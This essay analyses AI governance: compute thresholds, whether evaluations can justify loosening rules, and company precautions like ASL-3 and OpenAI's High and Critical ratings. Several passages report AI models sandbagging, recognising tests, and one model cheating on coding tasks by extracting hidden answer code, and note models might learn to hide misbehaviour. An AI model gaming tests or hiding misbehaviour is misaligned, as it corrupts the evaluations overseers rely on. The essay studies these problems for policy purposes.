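A dangerous test result can tighten the controls immediately, while loosening them depends on averages over weeks to a few quarters. Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks is imperfect. Supervisors can audit a bank's balance sheet, but there are no equivalent accounts for AI capability, and no central bank can step in after a disaster. The limits in the example are only illustrative, and no US agency has the power to run the system, so Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

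### How completely each proposal runs in both directions

| Proposal | What tightens the rules | What loosens them | Who decides | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitments | A model has, or comes near, a dangerous capability | No result specified | The developer, later perhaps a regulator | Not specified |
| Risk thresholds | The estimated risk exceeds the limit | A lower estimate, as one consideration among several | The company, ideally within limits set by a regulator | At each major decision |
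| Benchmark score | A model scores as high as the reference model | The regulator chooses a stronger reference model | The regulator, with expert advice | Every six months |
| US capability-based definition | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | "Regularly" |
| Buffers | Faster progress, a dangerous result, little testing or poor disclosure | Slower progress, more independent testing, better results or fuller disclosure | A government coordinator | Weeks to a few quarters, but tightening can be immediate |

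The benchmark score has the clearest timetable for loosening rules, but the loosening has little to do with danger. If-then commitments address danger directly but include no step for loosening. Mehta's buffers come closest to both addressing danger and providing for loosening, but they are also the furthest from being used.

It makes sense for rules to tighten faster than they loosen. If a regulator loosens a rule three months late, companies lose money, but if it tightens one three months late, someone may already have stolen the model. This justifies making the procedure for loosening rules slower, but not omitting it, since an official who is afraid of blame is unlikely to create one.

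### A schedule with numbers

An invented rule shows what a complete version might look like:

1. Every model above 10^26 FLOP starts in the strict tier. Its developer must protect it against state-backed thieves and may offer it only to approved customers.
2. Two independent evaluators each test it for three things: help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to escape human control.
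3. If all six results are clean, the regulator moves the model to a lighter tier, where the developer only has to report on it.
4. If any result is not clean, the model stays in the strict tier and the developer may request another round.
5. When the model's score on a fixed set of general benchmarks has risen by 10 points, it returns to the strict tier for a new round.

A round takes four months, including the regulator's decision.

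Suppose a model is harmless, but each test has a 10 per cent chance of giving a false alarm or an unclear result. The chance of six clean results is 0.9^6, or 53 per cent, so the model needs 1.9 rounds on average and leaves the strict tier after seven or eight months. If 30 per cent of results are unclear, the chance falls to 12 per cent and the average wait grows to 34 months. Few customers may still want the model by then, so although the rule allows restrictions to be loosened, it works like a permanent one for most of the model's commercial life.

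The legislature could accept five clean results out of six, or let developers repeat a single unclear test. Either change would make it easier for both harmless and dangerous models to reach the lighter tier. Suppose a model is dangerous in one of the three fields, and each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. Both miss it 4 per cent of the time, and after allowing for false alarms in the other tests, the model has a 2.6 per cent chance of wrongly reaching the lighter tier in each round. Over four rounds, that chance rises to 10 per cent. A developer that can keep trying will eventually pass by chance, so the rule needs to limit attempts or require the developer to change something between them.

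These figures are also correct only if the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they use the same questions and overlook the same things, the second evaluator adds little, and the chance of error in the first round alone could be about 13 per cent. Evaluators with different methods would catch more but would also disagree more, and because the rule requires six clean results, any disagreement counts against the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. That would reduce disagreement but would not prevent errors that all the evaluators share.

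Retesting can keep a model in the strict tier even if it passes every time. If improvements add 10 points every six months, the model spends four of those months in the strict tier being retested and two in the lighter one. If they add 10 points every four months, it never leaves the strict tier. The developer could avoid retests by no longer improving the model, but it would be odd for a safety rule to encourage that, especially if the improvements include security fixes. The regulator could let the model stay in the lighter tier during the retest, but then the public would be using an untested upgrade for up to four months. Requiring a retest only after a larger gain, say 20 points, would make retests less frequent but allow more untested changes between them.

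The regulator, finally, has to act on the results, unless the law counts its silence as consent.

### Exit conditions in calls for a halt

People who call for a halt to AI development also have to decide what would end it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter in which it asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, the companies and outside experts were to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

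Anyone can check whether six months have passed or whether audited protocols exist, but neither fact shows that a particular model is safe. The phrase "at least" also makes six months a minimum with no maximum. Requiring safety beyond a reasonable doubt comes closer to requiring a test result, but courts rely on judges, juries and centuries of practice to apply that standard. AI evaluators would first have to agree on what counts as a reasonable doubt.

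The same organisation's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Pollsters could measure both conditions if somebody first decided which scientists to ask and how large a majority to require. Because both conditions depend on opinion, evaluations could help to end the ban only by changing people's minds. Carlsmith's warning about near-complete consensus applies if "broad" comes to mean nearly everyone.

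Karnofsky's own condition, in *We're Not Ready*, is more gradual. He would end a pause once it was clear how to advance by some amount with negligible catastrophic risk, then pause again before going beyond that. This requires enough scientific understanding to be sure of quickly noticing early signs of a dangerous capability. Part of this could be tested now by having one team train a model with a hidden skill and another try to find the skill without knowing what it is. A risk threshold could supply the number still needed to define "negligible".

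*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the if-then idea to the past. It argues that AI has already met or nearly met the conditions for a pause that people would have written in 2020, for instance by behaving in ways that look deceptive. The post makes a good point about shifting standards, since it is tempting to redraw a line just before a model crosses it. But people also learn, and some conditions from 2020 may have been poor guides to danger. The post then calls on companies to pause because nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate. No evaluation result could end that pause until somebody specified those safeguards.

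Companies' promises to pause can have the same gap. In 2023, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay complained that the companies' policies specified neither how long a pause would last nor the conditions for restarting. OpenAI had to decide this for itself during its second pause of 2026, which it ended after repairing the barriers around its models. That condition was easier to test than any in the letters because it concerned the barriers rather than what the models could do.

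## Whether a fixed compute line tightens or loosens by itself

A fixed compute threshold can become stricter or looser without being amended. As training runs grow, it covers more models, but as algorithmic efficiency improves, increasingly capable models can be trained below it. The same law can therefore be getting stricter as measured by how many models it regulates and looser as measured by how many dangerous models it misses.

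### More models cross the line

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, according to the research institute Epoch AI. By around mid-2025, the institute had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but couldn't rule out that they had reached it. The 33 models came from the big American developers, France's Mistral, several Chinese companies and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

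Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to cross 10^26, the US states' threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) projects how many will follow. It first estimates each year's largest training run from spending, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will trail the largest one in roughly the pattern they have followed since 2010.

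In the median scenario, about 10 notable models exceed 10^26 operations of training compute by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is about 60 if investment stalls and more than 500 if it booms. A training run of 10^26 operations, which marked the frontier in 2025, would be average for a notable model in 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower European threshold by the end of 2028.

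Epoch AI's projections probably undercount the models that exceed thresholds far below the frontier, because they cover only models notable for their performance, influence or use. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, but only 84 of them were both notable and documented well enough for a specific compute estimate.

More covered models also mean more work for the regulator. If the 35 or so people who work on enforcement at the EU's AI Office split up the models in GovAI's forecast, each would oversee three to nine. Unless the office grows, the threshold could cover more models every year while each one gets less attention.

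A fixed threshold also covers more universities and small firms over time, because computing power is getting cheaper. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $21 million in 2027.

### Equal capability for less compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, scores 2.09. Two smaller OpenAI models, o1-mini and o4-mini, score 2.16 and 2.47 on their high reasoning settings, although Epoch AI thinks both probably took less than 10^25.

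Under the EU threshold, GPT-4.5 would therefore be presumed to be among the most advanced models, but two models that outscore it would not. The benchmarks emphasise mathematics and reasoning, which suits the small models, so GPT-4.5 may still be better at other things. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if it is aware of the model.

To measure how fast efficiency improves, Ho and colleagues relate each model's score to its compute:

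C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score and F the training compute. The slope k shows how much the score rises with more compute, and b captures everything else, mainly better methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with e^(Δb ÷ k) times less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate Δb at 0.297 for the leading models and k at 0.168:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

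The compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This estimate draws on three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The result varies by generation. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold reduction a year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the range is from no reduction to fiftyfold.

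Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds 16- to 60-fold. A researcher who worked on several of these studies guesses tenfold in an Epoch AI newsletter post, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two- and 50-fold.

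The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An often-cited figure of threefold a year uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main training run. MIRI's estimate uses data from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages, such as training a model to reason at length. It also measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This rate is more relevant to a threshold meant to contain a dangerous capability, because the danger doesn't depend on whether the developer was the first to reach it.

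The data are also limited. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd estimate of progress. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Repeating that gain every month would make training about 244 million times more efficient in a year. Developers may also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

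*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

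Some of the measured yearly gain may therefore come from larger training runs that make better use of old inventions. If so, models trained below a fixed threshold gain less capability each year than the estimates imply, because one company's larger transformer doesn't reduce the compute another company needs to match an older model. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the results extrapolate only to 10^23, a thousand times below the US states' threshold. Ho and colleagues note that efficiency might improve faster at large scales than at small ones, but they lacked the data to check.

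### Distillation and thinking time

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. At that ratio, a distilled version of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations would take 6 × 10^24, which is below both the EU and US thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny compared with today's models, so the ratio may not hold for them.

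The outcome also depends on which compute the law counts. When a large model writes training examples for a small one, the EU's definition would add the operations used to write them to the small model's total. If the law also counted the much larger amount used to train the large model, the small model could cross the threshold, but the rule would then cover many modest models that learned only a little from a large one.

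Distillation alone does not make a small model more capable than the large model it learns from. Someone has to train the large model first, and because that model crosses the threshold, the regulator has a chance to find a dangerous capability before smaller models acquire it. The threshold can therefore give early warning of a capability, but it can't cover every model that has it.

Developers can also shift compute from training to answering questions, as they have with reasoning models such as o1. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the EU's threshold may miss the resulting capability gains unless lawyers stretch the phrase about cumulative training compute quite far.

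A model's abilities may therefore keep growing after the regulator has classified it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the computing capacity behind it grew 2.6-fold, so the same chips did about 1.8 times as much. That gain lets users run a model for longer on each task without adding to its training compute.

A law could also count the compute a model uses to answer questions, but that total would depend on customers as much as on the developer. A popular model would soon pass the threshold by answering billions of easy questions, while a criminal's single long session with a dangerous model would add very little to that model's total.

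### One threshold, two updates

Suppose, as an illustration, that the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year. After three years, the threshold would have to be:

To keep its distance from the frontier: 10^26 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^28

To catch the same capability: 10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

Officials could call either raising or lowering the threshold an update. Raising it would release many models from the rules, and lowering it would bring many more under them. The higher threshold would be about 3,400 times the lower one. If nobody changed the threshold, the largest training runs would exceed it by a factor 125 times greater than before, but a model just under it could do what once took 27 times as much compute.

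The first figure depends on a growth rate that is fairly well established, at least as a long-run average. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI put it at about fivefold a year. The second depends heavily on which efficiency estimate is right:

| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Threshold that catches the same capability after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Often-cited figure for 2012–2023 | 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 |
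| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | 10× | 10^23 |
| MIRI, low figure | 16× | 2.4 × 10^22 |

In 2025 hundreds of models already exceeded 10^23 operations, so a regulator that lowered the threshold to track a fixed capability at the middle rates would soon be supervising much of the ordinary AI industry. That would remove the main practical advantage of a compute threshold, that it selects few models.

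*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, describes two purposes that would move a threshold in opposite directions. A threshold meant to show regulators what is coming next should stay near the frontier and rise, while one meant to cover every model with a given capability should fall as efficiency improves. Peter Barnett wants to prevent catastrophically dangerous models, so for him the threshold must fall once developers can train such models below it.

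Erben and colleagues would prefer the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend that the EU raise it to 10^26 now and review it twice a year, because 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Like a relative threshold, the higher threshold would stop covering older models whether or not anyone had tested them. In Epoch AI's median projection, the number of notable models above 10^26 would pass 20 during 2026, so the new threshold would soon need raising too.

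### What the largest runs have actually done

Smooth fivefold growth is a simplification. GPT-5 took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to another Epoch AI analysis, because OpenAI concentrated on improving the model after pre-training. GPT-5 still scored much higher on the scale of Ho and colleagues, at 2.65 against 2.09. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

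A threshold that counts only the final training run leaves out the experiments that come before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on these experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a large run. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not put it markedly ahead of smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspect that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

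The largest publicly known training run has hardly grown since early 2025. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, compared with 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. If the record had grown fivefold a year since Grok-3, it would have reached about 6.7 × 10^27 by October 2026. The largest runs may have stopped growing that fast, Grok-3 may have been unusually large for its time, or companies may have trained much larger models without disclosing the figures.

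Public data can't settle whether a fixed compute line tightens or loosens by itself. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none from 2026, and even for older models, Epoch AI often has to infer compute from benchmark results. It labels only nine of the list's 33 entries high-precision. In its wider database, it warns that figures marked "speculative" may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, which is more than the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds.

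If training runs have stopped growing, fewer new models will cross a fixed threshold than projected, though falling prices will still bring in more developers. Efficiency gains would then matter more, and the threshold would mostly loosen. But those gains might also slow if they depend on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests.

### Hooker's critique, two years on

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objected to fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models often outperformed much larger ones. She concluded that the thresholds in force would probably fail to reduce risk, and recommended thresholds that change over time, used together with other measures of risk.

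When she published the essay in July 2024, no publicly known model had crossed 10^26 operations. The reasoning models that followed supported her point about size. Of the ten highest-scoring models in a selection published by Ho and colleagues in 2025, three were small models that Epoch AI thinks took less than 10^25 operations to train. California, New York and Illinois have adopted fixed compute thresholds anyway.

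Her conclusion that thresholds would fail is harder to assess. All three small models came from OpenAI, which had also trained models above the threshold, so a regulator watching the covered companies would already have been watching OpenAI. This supports using compute as a first filter, though not as a measure of danger. The support would be weaker if the next small, highly capable model came from a company that had never crossed the threshold.

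### Data that would settle it

The number of models above the threshold shows only how much work the rule creates. To find out whether the rule also misses dangerous models, a regulator would need to track the least compute anyone has used to reach a given dangerous capability, using the same tests each year. If that amount stayed above 10^26 operations, efficiency gains would not yet have weakened a threshold set there.

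This means testing some models below the threshold, where the strict duties to evaluate don't apply. A regulator could test a random sample of them each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in the first year 20 of 40 covered models have a dangerous capability, and none of 100 models sampled from 1,000 below the threshold do. Three years later, 30 of 120 covered models have it, as do 5 of 100 models in a new sample from 1,000 below the threshold.

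The rule now covers 90 harmless models, up from 20, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But judging from the sample, about 50 dangerous models now escape the rule, so there is also a reason to lower it. If only one figure had risen, the regulator would know which way to move the threshold. No single threshold would fix both problems, so the regulator would have to rely more on testing.

The regulator would also need reliable compute figures. Erben and colleagues propose that companies estimate compute both by the formula and from their hardware, so that officials can compare the results. They also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The company might have understated its compute, or it might have found a more efficient way to train, in which case other developers might soon reach the same capability below the threshold.

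## Whether evaluations can justify loosening a rule

If no single compute threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones, regulators have to judge each model individually. Whether they can loosen a rule then depends on how much they can learn when testers look for a dangerous capability and don't find it.

### What a clean result proves

In a hypothetical example, a law covers 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous. Exempting a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as restricting a model, so an exemption is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1 in 50 (2 per cent). Before testing, each model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the restrictions stay.

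The regulator then tests every model. The test gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of harmless models, so 810 of the 900 get a clean result. If it catches 70 per cent of the dangerous ones, another 30 clean results are wrong:

30 ÷ (30 + 810) = 3.6 per cent

That is still above 2 per cent, so the regulator should exempt none of the 840, although 810 of them are harmless. A test that catches 90 per cent would miss only 10 dangerous models:

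10 ÷ (10 + 810) = 1.2 per cent

Now the regulator can exempt every model with a clean result. The break-even is a test that catches just under 84 per cent of dangerous models. It moves a good deal if the assumptions change:

| Models that are dangerous | False alarms | Harm relative to cost of restriction | Share of dangerous models the test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50 times | 83.5% |
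| 5% | 10% | 50 times | 65.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 50 times | 95.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 50 times | 87.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 500 times | 98.4% |

Two officials could agree about a test and its result but disagree about the exemption because one thinks an accident would be ten times worse than the other expects. False alarms also matter. When a test wrongly flags more harmless models, fewer of them pass, so dangerous models make up a larger share of the models that pass.

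A regulator could combine weaker tests. Two tests that each catch 70 per cent would together be as reassuring as the single 90 per cent test, but only if their errors are independent.

This is hard to apply to real models, mainly because nobody knows the catch rate. To measure it directly, testers would need a large collection of models already known to be dangerous.

### What limits real tests

Testers try to bring out what a model can do, which they call elicitation. If they fail, they can underestimate it. Heim and Koessler point out that slight changes in a question's wording can greatly change the results. The test set-up matters too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its users, could not complete a simulated attack on an online shop's network, even with hints. It usually succeeded when testers gave it part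 of the solution as code. An attacker skilled enough to supply that part would find the agent more useful than its unaided score suggests.

Tests can also go wrong. While an outside group, SecureBio, was testing the agent's knowledge of biology, the product apparently changed. The agent stopped running long series of searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. On the affected questions, it did worse than an older OpenAI model. SecureBio noticed, but a less attentive tester might have recorded a reassuring result. OpenAI treats its evaluation results as lower bounds on what the model can do.

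A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because whatever made the first result misleading will probably affect the next one too.

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ran into another problem, which was that the model cheated. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

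METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

If a law required strict safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether they applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how the regulator treated cheating. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some ability to get around restrictions, which may be just as dangerous.

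METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to hide it. A clean result on this kind of test can therefore be ambiguous even when testers have made no mistakes.

Benchmarks have faults of their own. ChatGPT agent scored lower than its predecessor on a set of factual questions partly because its more thorough research exposed possible errors in the marking scheme. Other benchmarks are saturated, meaning the best models score too highly for the results to distinguish between them. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder the test would have to be for the model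 to fail.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also raises the possibility of contamination, where a model has already seen the answers. OpenAI therefore wrote a new test using 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so it mainly causes false alarms, whereas poor elicitation lets dangerous models pass.

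### Precautions taken without proof

AI companies have already had to decide what to do when tests neither find a dangerous capability nor rule it out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not determined whether the model had reached a capability threshold that required them. Its policy at the time also required these safeguards if the company had not yet established that a model was far enough below such a threshold.

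The safeguards included filters to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One control limited how quickly data could leave Anthropic's systems. Because a model's files are large, the limit makes it harder to copy them out before anyone notices.

Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. Defenders of precautionary rules want this kind of provision for loosening them, though Anthropic's use of the word "may" left the decision to the company. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever reached that conclusion about Opus 4. It kept ASL-3 for the later Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

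In July 2025 OpenAI similarly rated ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical risk, a level it defines as covering systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and its test results were mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten very difficult biology questions that depended on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for the older model o3. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models. Seven outside experts found it very knowledgeable, but it made mistakes that could set someone with some experience back by months.

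OpenAI explained that its models had been close to the High level for some time. Each recent improvement looked minor, but a series of them could bring a model to that level. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI then gave the same justification for rating gpt-5-thinking High.

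This makes it hard for a company's newest model to lose a precautionary rating, because new models are usually more capable than old ones. The company could instead try to clear the old model, but it would have little reason to pay for a long study of a product its customers were already replacing. A precaution can therefore continue from one model to the next without anyone finding out whether it was necessary for the first one.

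The case of GPT-6 Astra ended differently. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of skill at cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

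OpenAI then kept testing Astra. When experts set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The additional evidence settled the question in less than four weeks and justified keeping the precautions.

These cases show that the companies can quickly confirm a capability when a model has it, though confirming its absence takes much longer. We can't estimate from them how often further testing would clear a model, because companies apply precautions mainly to models they already suspect of having the capability.

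### Narrower filters and vetted users

Companies have loosened some precautions by making them more precise. If a filter flags a biology question to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as risky, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic changed the filter in August 2026, which reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in the company's own tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users should now see far fewer switches when they ask about laboratory results or symptoms.

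This does count as loosening based on evidence, but the evidence is about the filter, not the model. Anthropic presented the change as reducing false positives, not as a finding that Fable 5 had less knowledge of dangerous biology than the company had feared.

The percentage alone also doesn't show how safety changed. Suppose a filter receives 100,000 harmless questions and 100 dangerous ones, and blocks 2,000 of the harmless ones and 95 of the dangerous ones. A better filter might block only 300 harmless questions and still block 95 dangerous ones. But a company could also reach 300 by making the old filter less sensitive, and it might then block only 70 dangerous ones. Judging the change therefore requires knowing how many questions of each kind the filter blocks.

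Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a change in the company's rules. It let people use the model to find software flaws, though not to develop ways of exploiting them, so some requests it had once blocked became acceptable.

Another approach is to loosen the rules for particular users. Anthropic has worked with the US government on a programme that will give approved scientists access to Claude Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity skills to a small group of testers first, then to more people doing defensive work. It expected its safeguards to cause more inconvenience at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might interrupt tasks unrelated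 to cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

Vetting customers works because a model's danger depends on who uses it. A hospital researcher and a terrorist might ask the same question, and testing the model alone can't show which of them is asking. A compute law could therefore allow lighter safeguards for approved customers while keeping strict ones for the public, even if nobody could show that the model was harmless.

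### The trial with novices

The best evidence so far that a precaution might be stricter than necessary comes from a 2025 laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested whether AI helped people with little laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

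Researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their usual safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, where they tried five tasks that included growing cells and producing a virus. Staff taught them safety but gave them no scientific instructions. The people who marked the results did not know which group each sample came from.

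The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) did so, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner on average. More people in the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

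The trial is useful evidence about the precautions taken in 2025. Its models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under ASL-3 only a month before the trial began, and OpenAI's o3. Both companies had relied heavily on written tests, and the trial suggests that high scores on such tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

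But the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. These percentages work like the catch rates in the invented example. If a dangerous model were one that doubled a novice's odds, a clean result from this trial would reduce a 10 per cent chance of danger only to about 7 per cent. With a tripling, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent, which is still above 2 per cent.

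The results are also hard to compare with proposed limits. Karnofsky's example would require safeguards if a novice with six months and a model's help had more than a 10 per cent chance of making a weapon. The trial's 5.2 per cent is lower, but participants had at most 156 hours, compared with about 1,000 in six months of full-time work. On the other hand, they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would have made success less likely.

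The trial also cannot rule out risks from newer models. Most of the models it tested dated from the first half of 2025, and participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so. People may also get better at using AI. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, which could matter when a beginner is trying to work out whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and point to newer specialised biology systems that make fewer errors.

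Publication alone took about six months after the trial's last session. If a regulator required a trial like this before loosening a rule, the results would usually cover models that companies had already replaced.

### Clearing a model by comparison

Most models are not at the frontier, and evaluators can clear many of them just by showing that they are weaker than a model people already use without serious harm. Evaluators don't have to rule out dangerous capabilities to do this.

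Anthropic has repeatedly released weaker models with lighter safeguards. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, and The Decoder reported that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, did not fall under it either. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that Anthropic's tests found only limited risks of the model helping with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released it under the less restrictive ASL-2 while keeping its larger models under ASL-3.

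Comparison with existing models can also support a judgment when direct measurement fails. METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. METR therefore concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. More recently, Anthropic noted that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was no more capable than its most advanced models and did worse than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of its tests.

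Some testing errors cancel out when testers compare a new model with an old one. If they draw out only 60 per cent of what each model can do, they underestimate both but may still rank them correctly. This advantage disappears if the new model's abilities are harder to draw out than the old one's, if the new model deliberately underperforms, or if both models have reached the top of the benchmark.

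The older model's record must also be relevant. If it caused no harm because strict filters blocked dangerous requests, its record is little evidence that a weaker model would be safe without those filters. So the record of Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 would be poor support for releasing Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2. A better comparison would be a model stronger than Haiku 4.5 that had been widely used under ASL-2.

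Even a relevant record may be too short to justify loosening a rule, because an absence of disasters is much weaker evidence against rare harms than against common ones. A model with a 10 per cent chance each year of enabling a catastrophe would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through its first year without one, and a 59 per cent chance of getting through five years.

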